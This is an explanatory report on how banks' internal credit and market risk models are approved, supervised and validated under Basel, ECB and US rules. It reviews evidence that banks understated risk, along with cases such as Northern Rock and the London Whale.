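K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

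Risk weight = 12.5 × K

K is the capital needed per euro of the loan. N is the standard normal distribution function and G is its inverse. The factor 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%, and it turns a capital requirement into a risk weight. The Committee also fixed the other two terms:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

R measures how strongly a borrower's fortunes depend on the general economy. It lies between 12% and 24%, and is higher for safer companies because they rarely default for reasons of their own, so if one does default, a recession is more likely to be the cause. The formula then reduces R for smaller companies. The term b adds capital for longer loans, which have more time to go bad.

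The table works through the formula for a loan to a large company, using two estimates of PD. The loan has an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the economy, R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Probability of default in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year (previous line × 45%) | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Minus average loss (PD × 45%) | 5.86% | 4.17% |
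| Adjustment for maturity | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
| Capital per euro, K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 92.3% | 69.6% |

The results match the official table in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). A bank with €1 billion of such loans needs €73.9 million of capital at a PD of 1% and €55.7 million at 0.5%. Halving the estimated PD cuts the requirement by about €18 million, or a quarter, without any change in the loans. After evidence that some models understated risk, regulators later limited such reductions with an output floor, a minimum for the capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models.

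It is hard to catch a bank that uses a probability of default (PD) of 0.5% when the true figure is 1%. A trading model produces 250 results a year, but each borrower produces only one, default or no default. Suppose a bank assigns a PD of 0.5% to 200 borrowers, so it expects one default a year. If the true PD is 1% and defaults are independent, the bank will still see one default or none in about 40% of years. In practice defaults cluster in recessions, so a few good years are even weaker evidence that the bank's estimate is right.

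The Committee chose the once-in-a-thousand-years standard partly to protect against errors in the banks' estimates. It also made the capital for a loan depend only on that loan, not on the rest of the bank's portfolio, because it thought a more advanced calculation would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. A supervisor can therefore check the arithmetic easily and concentrate on how the bank arrived at the PD.

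Some portfolios have too few defaults even for that. In 2022 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed restricting banks' use of their own estimates for loans to governments, banks and large companies, according to the PRA's *Credit risk* (2024).

### One application, from data to decision

Suppose a large bank in the euro area wants to use its own estimates of the probability of default (PD) on loans to companies. Its supervisor, the ECB, explains in its guide that EU law requires it to grant permission if the bank meets the requirements (ECB, 2025). The ECB therefore can't refuse just because it dislikes such models, and any dispute is about whether the bank meets the requirements.

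#### Data and a track record

A bank has to start preparing years before it applies for approval. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the international standard in force since 2023, requires at least five years of default data from at least one source, with a representative mix of good and bad years. The bank must sort its borrowers into at least seven grades, plus one for those that have defaulted. It must also add a margin of conservatism to its estimates, and a larger one where the data are poor.

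The bank must also have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years, so when the supervisor first decides on the model, the bank has normally already been relying on something like it.

The documentation has to be detailed enough for an auditor or supervisor to reproduce the ratings. This applies even if the bank buys the model from an outside vendor that considers it a trade secret. Under the standard, the vendor and the bank must satisfy the supervisor, so they can keep a proprietary model secret from the public and competitors but not from the supervisor.

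#### The use test

The bank then has to pass the use test by showing that its ratings and estimates play an essential role in running the business, for example in approving loans and managing risk. Supervisors do not accept a model that exists only to calculate the capital requirement.

The Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006) explains why a bank must use its risk estimates in its own business. If a bank used them only to calculate capital, it might prefer low estimates to accurate ones and would have little reason to keep them up to date. If it also uses them to set prices and credit limits, errors cost it money. The estimates don't have to be identical everywhere, because capital rules sometimes require an adjustment that makes no sense for pricing. But a bank that assumed a 1% probability of default when setting interest rates and 0.5% when calculating capital would have to justify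 the difference. The use test is still part of the Committee's January 2026 guidelines (BIS, 2026).

The test works only if the people who use the estimates want them to be right. A loan officer with a sales target may prefer a low probability of default because it helps get the loan approved. The standard deals with this separately, by requiring that someone who doesn't stand to benefit from the loan assign or approve the rating.

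#### Checks inside the bank

Before the supervisor looks at the model, the bank has to check it. The standard requires a credit risk control unit that is independent of the staff who make the loans, and a review at least once a year by internal audit or an equally independent function. The board, or one of its committees, and senior management must approve the main parts of the system.

Validation is a check by people who did not build the model and do not gain from its use. The control unit fits this definition only partly, because it is independent of the lenders but the standard also requires it to help develop the models. Supervisors have written separate rules on how far a model's builders can also check it.

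#### Filing and investigation

According to the ECB's page *Internal model investigations*, the bank next confirms its application date with its Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national staff responsible for that bank, at least four months ahead. It sends a preliminary package at least two months before that date, and then the application itself.

During an investigation, the ECB's inspectors look at the loans the model covers and at how the bank uses its results. They check the computer systems, the data the bank used to build the model, and the data it feeds in now. They also evaluate how well the model predicts risk, including through backtests and tests under different market conditions, and challenge its results where they can. They examine much more than the formula because a good model produces bad numbers if the bank gives it bad data.

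The inspectors' work leads to a draft decision, which the ECB's Supervisory Board must endorse and its Governing Council must adopt. The Central Bank of Ireland says its own process for a related type of model can end in approval, conditional approval or rejection, with full written reasons. A condition might require the bank to fix a weakness by a deadline, or to hold extra capital until it does.

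Supervision continues after approval. A bank that later falls short of the requirements has to produce an acceptable plan for meeting them again or show that the shortfall makes no material difference to its risk. The supervisor can demand more capital in the meantime, and if the bank does neither, the supervisor will reconsider whether it may use the approach at all. A bank that lost permission would go back to the standard risk weights, which for many loans means more capital. The supervisor can realistically use this penalty because the bank could keep lending and even keep using the model in its business.

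### When a change needs approval

Banks keep changing their models, so approving only the first version would achieve little. EU rules distinguish between changes to how a model works and extensions, in which a bank uses an approved model for more loans or another subsidiary. Banks need the ECB's approval for material changes and extensions, but only have to notify it of others. They give notice of some before introducing them and of others afterwards, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2018).

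Unlike an AI lab under the California and New York laws, a bank doesn't decide on its own which changes to a model are material. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for the EU, uses numerical thresholds and a list of types of change to define materiality.

The EBA had classed so many model changes as material that they were straining supervisors' resources, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026). The EBA's final draft of new standards, published on 30 March 2026, relies more on the thresholds. Banks would still need prior approval to change the definition of default, redevelop a model or adopt new methods of quantifying risk, but many other changes would require only notice, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on Draft RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026).

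### The ECB's reform of October 2026

Until recently, a bank that wanted to make a material change to a credit model had to wait for the result of an on-site investigation. *Less and faster IRB model changes*, by Advisori, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject, puts the usual delay at 12 to 18 months. Since 1 October 2026, a bank can usually introduce such a change soon after it files a complete application.

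The ECB (2026) announced the terms on 30 March. The bank's internal control function must credibly confirm that the revised model meets the requirements. The bank must also have met any obligations from earlier ECB decisions about the model, and be ready to introduce the change within three months of the new decision. The bank still needs the ECB's permission, but the ECB can now give it before examining the new model in depth. The ECB can insist on the old procedure in sensitive cases.

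The main safeguard is a limit on how much capital the bank can save by changing its model. After a material change, the capital requirement for the loans the model covers can't fall more than 2% below its current level, and after an extension it can't fall at all. The ECB lifts this limit only after an on-site investigation of the new model.

In the earlier example, a new model cut the PD on €1 billion of loans from 1% to 0.5%. If the model covers only those loans, the bank would have saved nothing under the old rules until the ECB approved the change, and then the full €18.2 million. Under the new rules, the bank can save about €1.5 million immediately, but the other €16.7 million only after the investigation.

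#### The case for it

Waiting hurt supervision as well as banks. A bank with an improved model had to keep running the old one alongside it, sometimes for long periods, even if the new model fixed a weakness that the ECB itself had found.

The old system also let banks largely decide which models were inspected. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of banks' own models in 2025, and requests from banks led to more than 90% of them. A bank that left a poor model alone was less likely to be inspected than one that tried to improve it. The ECB now wants to direct more of its inspections at models whose results look unusual next to other banks' results, or that may not cope with a changing economy.

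The ECB also says it has more reason to trust the banks. Between 2016 and 2021 it carried out a large review of their models, and the EBA ran a separate repair programme. The ECB believes these efforts improved the models and the control functions that check them. There are also fewer models to supervise because banks have given some up. The ECB's *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025) reports that the number of rating systems fell by 18% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, mostly because banks chose simpler methods for small portfolios.

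#### The case against it

The same newsletter, from August 2025, contains much of the case against the reform. The ECB said it would check more strictly whether banks had tested a model before applying, to prevent "premature model investigations". It wanted to keep models with material deficiencies out of applications, and warned against frequent changes that left the underlying problems in place. It also told managers to let their control functions assess applications thoroughly and independently. The ECB probably wouldn't have said this if the applications had been consistently good. Yet seven months later it announced a procedure that relies on the control function's assurances.

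The control function works for the bank, which gains from a favourable answer. Under the old procedure, its staff knew that inspectors would soon check what they had signed. Now an inspection may come much later, especially if the bank is content with the capital floor. A bank has a reason to request an inspection if it wants the rest of its capital saving, but not if its new model leaves its capital requirement about the same, even though that model could still be wrong.

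The floor also has limits. It starts from the current capital requirement, so if the old model understated risk, the floor preserves most of the error. It also applies only to the total requirement for all the model's loans, so a new model could rate some borrowers far too leniently and others too harshly without the total falling by more than 2%. The bank would then use those ratings to decide who gets a loan.

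The reform is still easier to defend than a general switch to trusting banks, because the floor removes most of what a bank could gain financially by understating risk. The reform is therefore fairly safe where the main concern is that a bank will try to save capital, but less safe where the concern is an honest mistake that the bank's own staff have missed. The ECB must decide whether the control function's confirmation is credible before ECB inspectors have examined the new model, so it has to rely largely on what it already knows about the bank.

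## Did banks' approved models report risk truthfully?

Many approved models understated risk, especially at banks that were short of capital. Economists found this by comparing banks' estimates with the losses that followed, and with other banks' estimates for the same borrowers. The cause is harder to establish. A bank may choose a low estimate to reduce the capital it must hold, but it may also honestly disagree with other banks, or attract the borrowers whose risk it has underestimated.

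### Reported risk before and after approval

In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013) followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. Between 2007 and 2010, supervisors approved all of them to use their own models for credit risk. The economists calculated each bank's average risk weight (risk-weighted assets divided by total assets) and estimated how approval changed it, allowing for the bank's size, its lending and the state of the economy.

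The average risk weight fell from 51.5% to 48.6%. For a typical bank, this raised the capital ratio (capital divided by risk-weighted assets) from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

The regulators intended some fall. They had set the formula so that banks using their own models would need slightly less capital on average, to offset the cost of building them. The banks might also have moved into safer loans, measured the old ones more precisely, or relied in good faith on bad models. Mariathasan and Merrouche looked for evidence of each explanation.

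They could not rule out a move into safer loans. Few banks published a breakdown of their lending. Among those that did, the fall was no longer statistically significant in the main test, though it remained significant for weakly capitalised banks.

More precise measurement is a less convincing explanation. Among banks in the sample that later went bankrupt or needed a rescue, forced merger or nationalisation, reported risk rose beforehand at those that had not yet adopted their own models. It did not rise at those that had, and it fell at the weakly capitalised ones among them.

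Weakly capitalised banks reported no increase in bad loans after regulators approved their models, though an increase would be expected if the models were simply bad. Mariathasan and Merrouche admit, however, that a weak bank may be slow to classify a loan as bad.

Their main evidence that banks deliberately understated risk is that the fall was smaller in countries with stricter external audits, and larger where the supervisor had many such banks to oversee. They argue that closer supervision should curb manipulation but not honest mistakes. This seems too strong, because a good supervisor ought to catch some honest mistakes too. The result is better evidence that supervision mattered than that the banks understated risk on purpose.

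#### Northern Rock

At the end of June 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's bank regulator, approved the models of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender. The first Basel accord had given home mortgages a fixed risk weight of 50%. The bank's models produced much lower weights, so approval left it with more capital than the rules required. In July it used the surplus to raise its interim dividend by 30%.

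In August, lending largely stopped in the markets where Northern Rock borrowed much of its money. In September, after news broke that the Bank of England was giving it emergency support, depositors queued in the street to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008.

Northern Rock failed because it could no longer renew its own borrowing, a risk that the capital formula for loans ignores. The models estimated losses on mortgages and did not cause the run. But capital protects a bank against every kind of loss, so when the FSA approved models of one risk, it let the bank reduce its protection against all of them. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's 2008 report, *The run on the Rock*, criticised the FSA for allowing this when it was already worried about banks' access to funding.

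Northern Rock also misreported risk outside its models. Its published figures on late mortgage payments left out about 1,900 loans, and in 2010 the FSA fined two of its former executives over those figures.

### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), which uses the German central bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it, so German banks could not move all their loans to the new approach at once. For several years, the same bank had some company loans under its own models and others under the standard risk weights. It reported a probability of default (PD) for both, but only the PDs from approved models affected its capital requirement.

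The table compares the two groups of loans at the 45 banks that used their own models.

| | PD affects capital | PD does not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual defaults within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average risk weight under the formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks predicted too few defaults where a low prediction saved them capital, and slightly too many elsewhere. The approved models underestimated defaults in all five years, which included a recession and a recovery.

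The two groups contained different companies, so Behn and colleagues also took companies that had borrowed from at least two of the banks and compared the banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. The estimated probability of default (PD) was 22% to 29% lower at a bank where it affected the capital requirement. Correcting a typical PD for this difference would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

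The gap between predicted and actual defaults was widest for the companies banks rated safest. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups by reported probability of default and calculated the capital needed for every €100 lent without collateral.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of predicted | Capital using reported PDs | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
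| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across all the loans, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more. That figure is probably too high, because if banks make honest errors in both directions, the group with the lowest PDs will contain many loans that they rated too low by accident. This group accounts for €24.4 billion of the total. But the banks also predicted too few defaults in the group with the highest PDs, where honest errors should make the loans look riskier than they are. The comparison of estimates for the same company isn't skewed by honest errors in this way, so it is a more reliable measure of the size of the bias.

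#### Did the banks know?

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew their models understated risk. They charged more for loans they reported as safer, even among loans to the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. Supervisors did not see the rates.

The understatement was also larger where the banks had more to gain. Under the formula, required capital rises fastest when the probability of default (PD) is low, so a small cut there saves the most capital. And banks with thinner capital reported lower PDs for the same company than better capitalised banks did.

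However, when existing loans moved to the new approach, the banks' estimates of their probability of default stayed about the same. The underestimation was mostly in new loans. Actual defaults exceeded predictions by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010.

One possible reason is that bankers left out bad news that doesn't appear in a company's accounts, such as doubts about its managers. Another is a "winner's curse". Suppose five banks honestly estimate a company's risk and all make some error. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and gets the loan, and only its estimate enters the register, so the recorded estimates will be too low on average. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but it fits poorly with the interest rates, because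 an optimistic bank should win business by charging less.

The order in which supervisors approved models is unlikely to explain the result. Banks started with the models for which they had the most data, and supervisors held back the weaker ones, so the approved models should have been more accurate than the rest.

Behn and colleagues say that they are not alleging fraud. They think the banks used the discretion that the rules gave them.

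### Different banks, same borrower

Another way to test the models is to have many banks assess the same borrowers. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared 32 large international banks' risk estimates for a common set of governments, banks and companies. The Committee calculated how much each bank's estimates would change a capital ratio of 10%. At the extremes, the ratio rose or fell by about 2 percentage points, but for most banks the change was much smaller.

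Because the borrowers were the same, differences between the banks' loan books cannot explain this spread. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky they were. The Committee thought scarce data was an important cause, because governments, banks and large companies rarely default. The scarcity of defaults also meant that the exercise could not show which banks were right. Mariathasan and Merrouche note that the Committee's parallel work on trading models, published the same year, also found that banks' modelling choices were an important cause of differences in risk weights.

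Disagreement between banks' risk estimates is not, alone, evidence of bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks' estimates for loans they shared. The default probabilities differed substantially, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently higher or lower than the rest. The comparison would not have revealed bias if every bank had been lowering its estimates by the same amount.

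#### The link to thin capital

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) examined whether the banks with low risk estimates were also the ones that needed capital. It used confidential American data on 15 banks and nearly 15,000 shared loans from 2010 to 2013. For each loan and quarter, Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimated probability of default (PD) with the median of the banks that had reported one. One bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

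Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs), by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of capital ratio. Across whole loan portfolios, PDs differed by up to one percentage point between banks with little capital and banks with plenty, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third.

Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time to account for a possible innocent explanation, that some banks are just less cautious than others and therefore both hold less capital and worry less about borrowers. When a bank's capital ratio fell, its PDs fell relative to those of its peers. The link was also stronger for loans that made up a large part of the bank's lending, where a low PD saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

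They also could not explain the result by how banks choose loans. A bank with little capital might join only loans it considers low-risk, but the link was, if anything, stronger among new loans that the bank itself had arranged, where it had less freedom to choose.

They compared banks with each other and not with later defaults, so their data can't show whose estimates were accurate. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital. Those banks had a less direct motive than the ones in Germany, though they may have wanted to establish a favourable model before it counted.

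More recent evidence points the other way. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues (2026) studied the probabilities of default (PDs) that large American banks report to the Federal Reserve. The typical gap between the highest and lowest PD for the same borrower was 0.51 percentage points, about 90% of the median PD. But banks under less pressure for capital did not report systematically different PDs from other banks.

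Jin and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in the banks' information and models. In the transport industry, for example, some banks gave a borrower's profitability about four times as much weight as others. The banks also acted on their estimates, since those more pessimistic about a borrower were more likely to leave the loan later. This suggests that many of the estimates were sincere, although Jin and colleagues cannot fully rule out bias.

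American rules may explain part of the conflict. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*, the largest US banks must calculate their capital with both the standard weights and their own models, and use whichever result requires more capital. A low PD doesn't reduce a bank's capital requirement if the standard calculation already requires more. Plosser and Santos's sample also included foreign banks, and on one of their two measures of thin capital, the link was statistically significant only for those banks.

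### Trading losses beyond the reported limit

Trading gives a clearer test than lending because a bank that takes more risk should have a higher value at risk (VaR) but not more exceptions, which are days when it loses more than its VaR.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected the reported VaR and exceptions of 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. A correct model would have about 0.63 exceptions per quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. But this average conceals a large change over time:

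| Period | Average exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

The Swiss bank UBS had 25 exceptions in one quarter, and ten in a year are enough to put a bank in the red zone of the Basel backtest.

Part of this happened because nearly all the models relied on data from calm years and failed at once. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with the other banks in the same quarter to separate this shared failure from deliberate understatement. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, more than twice the usual number.

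The crisis itself could produce the same pattern, because the banks least prepared for it may have both lost the most capital and had the worst models. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks on either side of the border between the backtest's green and yellow zones, which lies between four and five exceptions a year. A bank in the green zone has a strong reason to stay there, while a bank that has just entered the yellow zone already faces extra scrutiny and has less to lose from another exception. Banks just over the border had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just under it.

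The test isn't perfect, because a bank with five recent exceptions may well have a somewhat worse model than a bank with four. But a small difference in quality would hardly produce five times as many exceptions.

Banks can understate VaR without breaking a rule because they choose how to use past data to estimate how much prices will move. Begley and colleagues found that when banks had less equity, their reported VaR reflected recent market volatility less closely. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected information on banks' methods, including the type of simulation and the amount of past data, and found that banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative ones.

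### Incentives, scarce data and weak supervision

The evidence that incentives influenced banks' risk estimates is strongest where the same bank, or different banks assessing the same borrower, gave lower estimates when doing so saved more capital. This applies to much of the understatement in Germany and to the extra VaR exceptions at banks with little capital. It probably also applies to part of what Plosser and Santos found, although the newer American evidence makes this less certain.

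Scarce data better explains why 32 banks gave different answers about governments and large companies that almost never default. It also explains much of the general failure of VaR models in 2007, since a few calm years contain little information about a crisis. Even a bank with no wish to save capital would have struggled to estimate risk from so little data.

Northern Rock was mainly a failure of supervision. The FSA had the authority to stop the bank from running down its capital, and didn't need a better mortgage model to see that the bank depended on short-term borrowing.

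The supervisory failure in Germany is easier to understand. Supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time, and each had too few defaults to test it well. Behn and colleagues, by contrast, could pool nearly 240,000 observations and compare banks with each other. They can't tell whether the supervisors were naive or too close to the banks, but scarce data made deliberate understatement of risk harder to detect.

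### Ranking risk, and the case for simple rules

Defenders of the models can rightly point out that they still rank borrowers better than crude risk weights do. In Germany, the approved models were better than those still awaiting approval at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not. The standard weights could hardly distinguish them, since they treated almost every unrated company the same. The Basel Committee's exercise also found broad agreement about which borrowers were riskier.

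But a capital requirement depends on the level of risk as well as how borrowers rank. Suppose a model gives two companies default probabilities of 0.2% and 0.4% when the true figures are 0.5% and 1%. The bank can use the model to decide which company should pay a higher interest rate, but it will hold too little capital for both.

Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, made the best-known case for simpler rules in "The dog and the frisbee", a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. Catching a frisbee is a hard problem in physics, but a dog can do it by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane argued that regulators, too, should use simple rules when they know little about the future. A model with many estimated numbers can fit the past closely and still predict badly, especially when crises are rare. The Basel rules had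 grown from 30 pages in the first accord to 347 in the second.

Haldane preferred to rely more on the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, without risk weights. Among about 100 large banks, the leverage ratio had been better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing those that failed in the financial crisis from those that survived.

The usual objection to a leverage ratio is that it treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling company alike. A bank that has to meet only this requirement can earn more by replacing the bond with the loan, without needing more capital. The first Basel accord created a milder version of this problem by giving all company loans the same risk weight.

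An early version of Mariathasan and Merrouche's paper, *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* (2012), found that for banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio predicted it better when the risk was high. These results partly support both sides, but they favour Haldane on the more important point, because banks need capital most in a crisis. They also support using both ratios, so that a bank can't satisfy the rules by holding a lot of risky assets or by giving its assets low risk weights. Basel III, the Committee's response to the financial crisis, required both by adding a minimum leverage ratio of 3%.

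### What the repairs achieved

#### The ECB's targeted review

The ECB tried to correct the models themselves. Its Targeted Review of Internal Models involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff, according to Behn and colleagues. By the time the review ended in 2021, the ECB had recorded over 5,800 shortcomings at 65 banks. Its decisions raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total for the models it had examined. At the basic 8% capital requirement, the banks needed roughly €22 billion more capital.

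If the errors had been random, corrections in both directions should largely have cancelled out. The large net increase therefore fits the evidence that models tended to understate risk. But the increase doesn't measure that bias alone, because supervisors also demand extra capital when a bank's data or documentation is poor, whether or not its estimate is too low.

The review showed that supervisors can find serious problems in approved models if they send enough people. But it took place roughly ten years after the first approvals, and it did not change what a bank gains from a low estimate of its risk.

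#### An end to models of operational risk

The Basel Committee stopped letting banks use their own models to set capital for operational risk, the risk of losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Basel II had allowed these models, but the largest losses are so rare that a bank may have only one or two in its records, or none. Different reasonable assumptions could therefore lead to very different capital requirements.

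In December 2017 the Committee replaced the models with a standard formula that uses a bank's income and, in most cases, its past losses. Banks cannot choose a favourable model under this formula, but a bank with better controls may get little credit for them until its record of losses improves.

#### The output floor

The same package introduced the output floor. Once it fully applies, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard approach would give.

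For the German loans with the lowest probabilities of default, the banks' estimates required €1.90 of capital per €100 lent, but actual defaults implied €6.10. The standard approach requires €8 for a company without a credit rating, and the floor is 72.5% of that, or €5.80. If the floor had applied to these loans alone, it would have closed most of the gap without anyone having to find the error in the model.

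In practice the floor applies to the bank as a whole, so a bank can still hold too little capital for one group of loans if its models require enough for the rest. The floor is also a poor guide to risk, because it raises the requirement as much for a bank whose loans are very safe as for one that has understated its risk.

Basel III also raised the lowest probability of default (PD) that a bank may use for company loans, from 0.03% to 0.05%. This would have made little difference in Germany, where the average PD in the safest group was already 0.06%, while the actual default rate was 0.53%.

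The major jurisdictions now treat the floor differently. In the EU it took effect in January 2025 at 50%, stands at 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. A temporary rule weakens it until the end of 2032 by letting banks calculate the floor with a weight of 65% instead of 100% for companies without a credit rating. A loan qualifies if the bank's own estimate of the company's PD, which is the kind of estimate the floor is supposed to guard against, is no more than 0.5%. The floor for such a loan then falls from €5.80 to about €3.80 per €100.

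The UK has delayed its version several times. The rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the floor should reach the full 72.5% in 2030.

The US already has a stricter limit, because the double calculation required of its largest banks works like a floor of 100%. On 19 March 2026, American regulators proposed to go further and replace the two calculations with one. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets would have to use standard methods for credit and operational risk (Orrick, 2026). The Federal Reserve approved the proposal by six votes to one, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, and comments were due by 18 June (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation [FDIC], 2026).

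If the regulators adopt the proposal, these banks will no longer be able to lower their capital requirement for a loan by lowering their estimate of its probability of default. For trading, the proposal restricts models less than the international standard does. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* notes that the proposal rejects the output floor for market risk, so supervisors would have to rely more on backtesting to catch a trading model that understates risk.

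## What does independent model validation require, and how has it failed?

Supervisors have too few staff to test every model themselves, so they expect banks to do most of the checking. A bank's own check is worth little if the people doing it built the model or gain from its use, so validators are meant to be independent of both groups. In 2011, American regulators set out what validation requires. Within a year, a validation team at JPMorgan approved a new model that greatly understated the risk in a portfolio, which went on to lose over $6 billion.

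### The guidance of 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Value at risk (VaR) calculations and credit scores both fit this definition. The inputs can be expert judgement, as long as the output is a number.

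A model can cause harm if it is wrong, or if staff use it for something it wasn't designed to do. A bank therefore needs an inventory of all its models, including those in development or recently retired. Each entry should give the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions, who built it, who checked it and when the next check is due. A variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry.

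Validation has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness. Validators examine the theory, data and assumptions behind the model, and test how far its results move when the inputs change.
- Ongoing monitoring. Once staff start using the model, validators check that its data and code are still correct, compare its results with those of other models, and look at how often staff override it.
- Outcomes analysis. Validators compare the model's results with what happened, for example through backtesting. When a bank revises a model, it should test the old and new versions against the same events.

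The bank should normally validate a model before anyone uses it. If validators find significant problems, the bank should bar the model's use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until staff have fixed them. Validators should reject a model that can't be fixed. After this first validation, the bank reviews each model at least once a year and validates any material change.

The guidance's main principle is "effective challenge", which means criticism by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. These critics need competence, incentives and influence. Competence includes knowing the business as well as the mathematics. Incentives are better when validators work separately from the developers and their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. The guidance suggests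 looking for cases in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of a validation.

The people who use a model can challenge it too, but they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A bank's internal auditors, who report to the board, should check that the validators are doing their job and have the right incentives to report problems. Auditors who help validate models shouldn't also judge the system as a whole.

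### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In London, it ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), and a task force of the bank's managers published its own report the same year.

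In mid-January 2012 the office took so much risk that the whole bank exceeded its VaR limit of $125 million. The bank raised the limit temporarily while the office pushed for approval of a new VaR model for the portfolio. A trader who thought the existing model was too conservative had asked for the new one. The bank approved it at the end of January, and the office's VaR for 27 January fell from $132 million to $66 million.

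The office was now well within its limit, though it had sold nothing. By the end of March, the portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value, and it lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The model contributed to the losses by removing an obstacle to the trades that caused them.

#### The spreadsheet

The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum instead. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%.

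The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change it affected. Smaller changes made the portfolio look less volatile, which lowered its VaR. The task force couldn't tell how much of the drop in VaR came from this error. It also couldn't tell when somebody had introduced the error, so the validators may have reviewed a version without it.

#### What the validators and supervisors knew

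JPMorgan's Model Review Group was separate from the investment office. The office's value-at-risk (VaR) model was built by someone who had never built one before. The group knew the model relied on spreadsheets and considered the manual process error-prone, but approved the model on the understanding that the office would improve the process. The office didn't complete the improvements, and the group didn't make sure it did.

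The group had seen only limited backtesting. It also decided not to compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model should be more accurate because it was more sophisticated. The task force found some evidence that the group had hurried under pressure from the investment office, and that this may have made it more willing to overlook the flaws.

A second warning came around the end of February. A different risk measure, which the bank calculated for new capital rules, suggested that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The investment office's chief market risk officer said the numbers looked like "garbage".

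The OCC had received notice in January of the breach, the new model and the large fall in VaR that the bank expected. According to the Senate report, the OCC didn't follow up, and it learned how large the trades were from press reports in April. On 10 May the bank announced that it had gone back to the old model. It corrected its Chief Investment Office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

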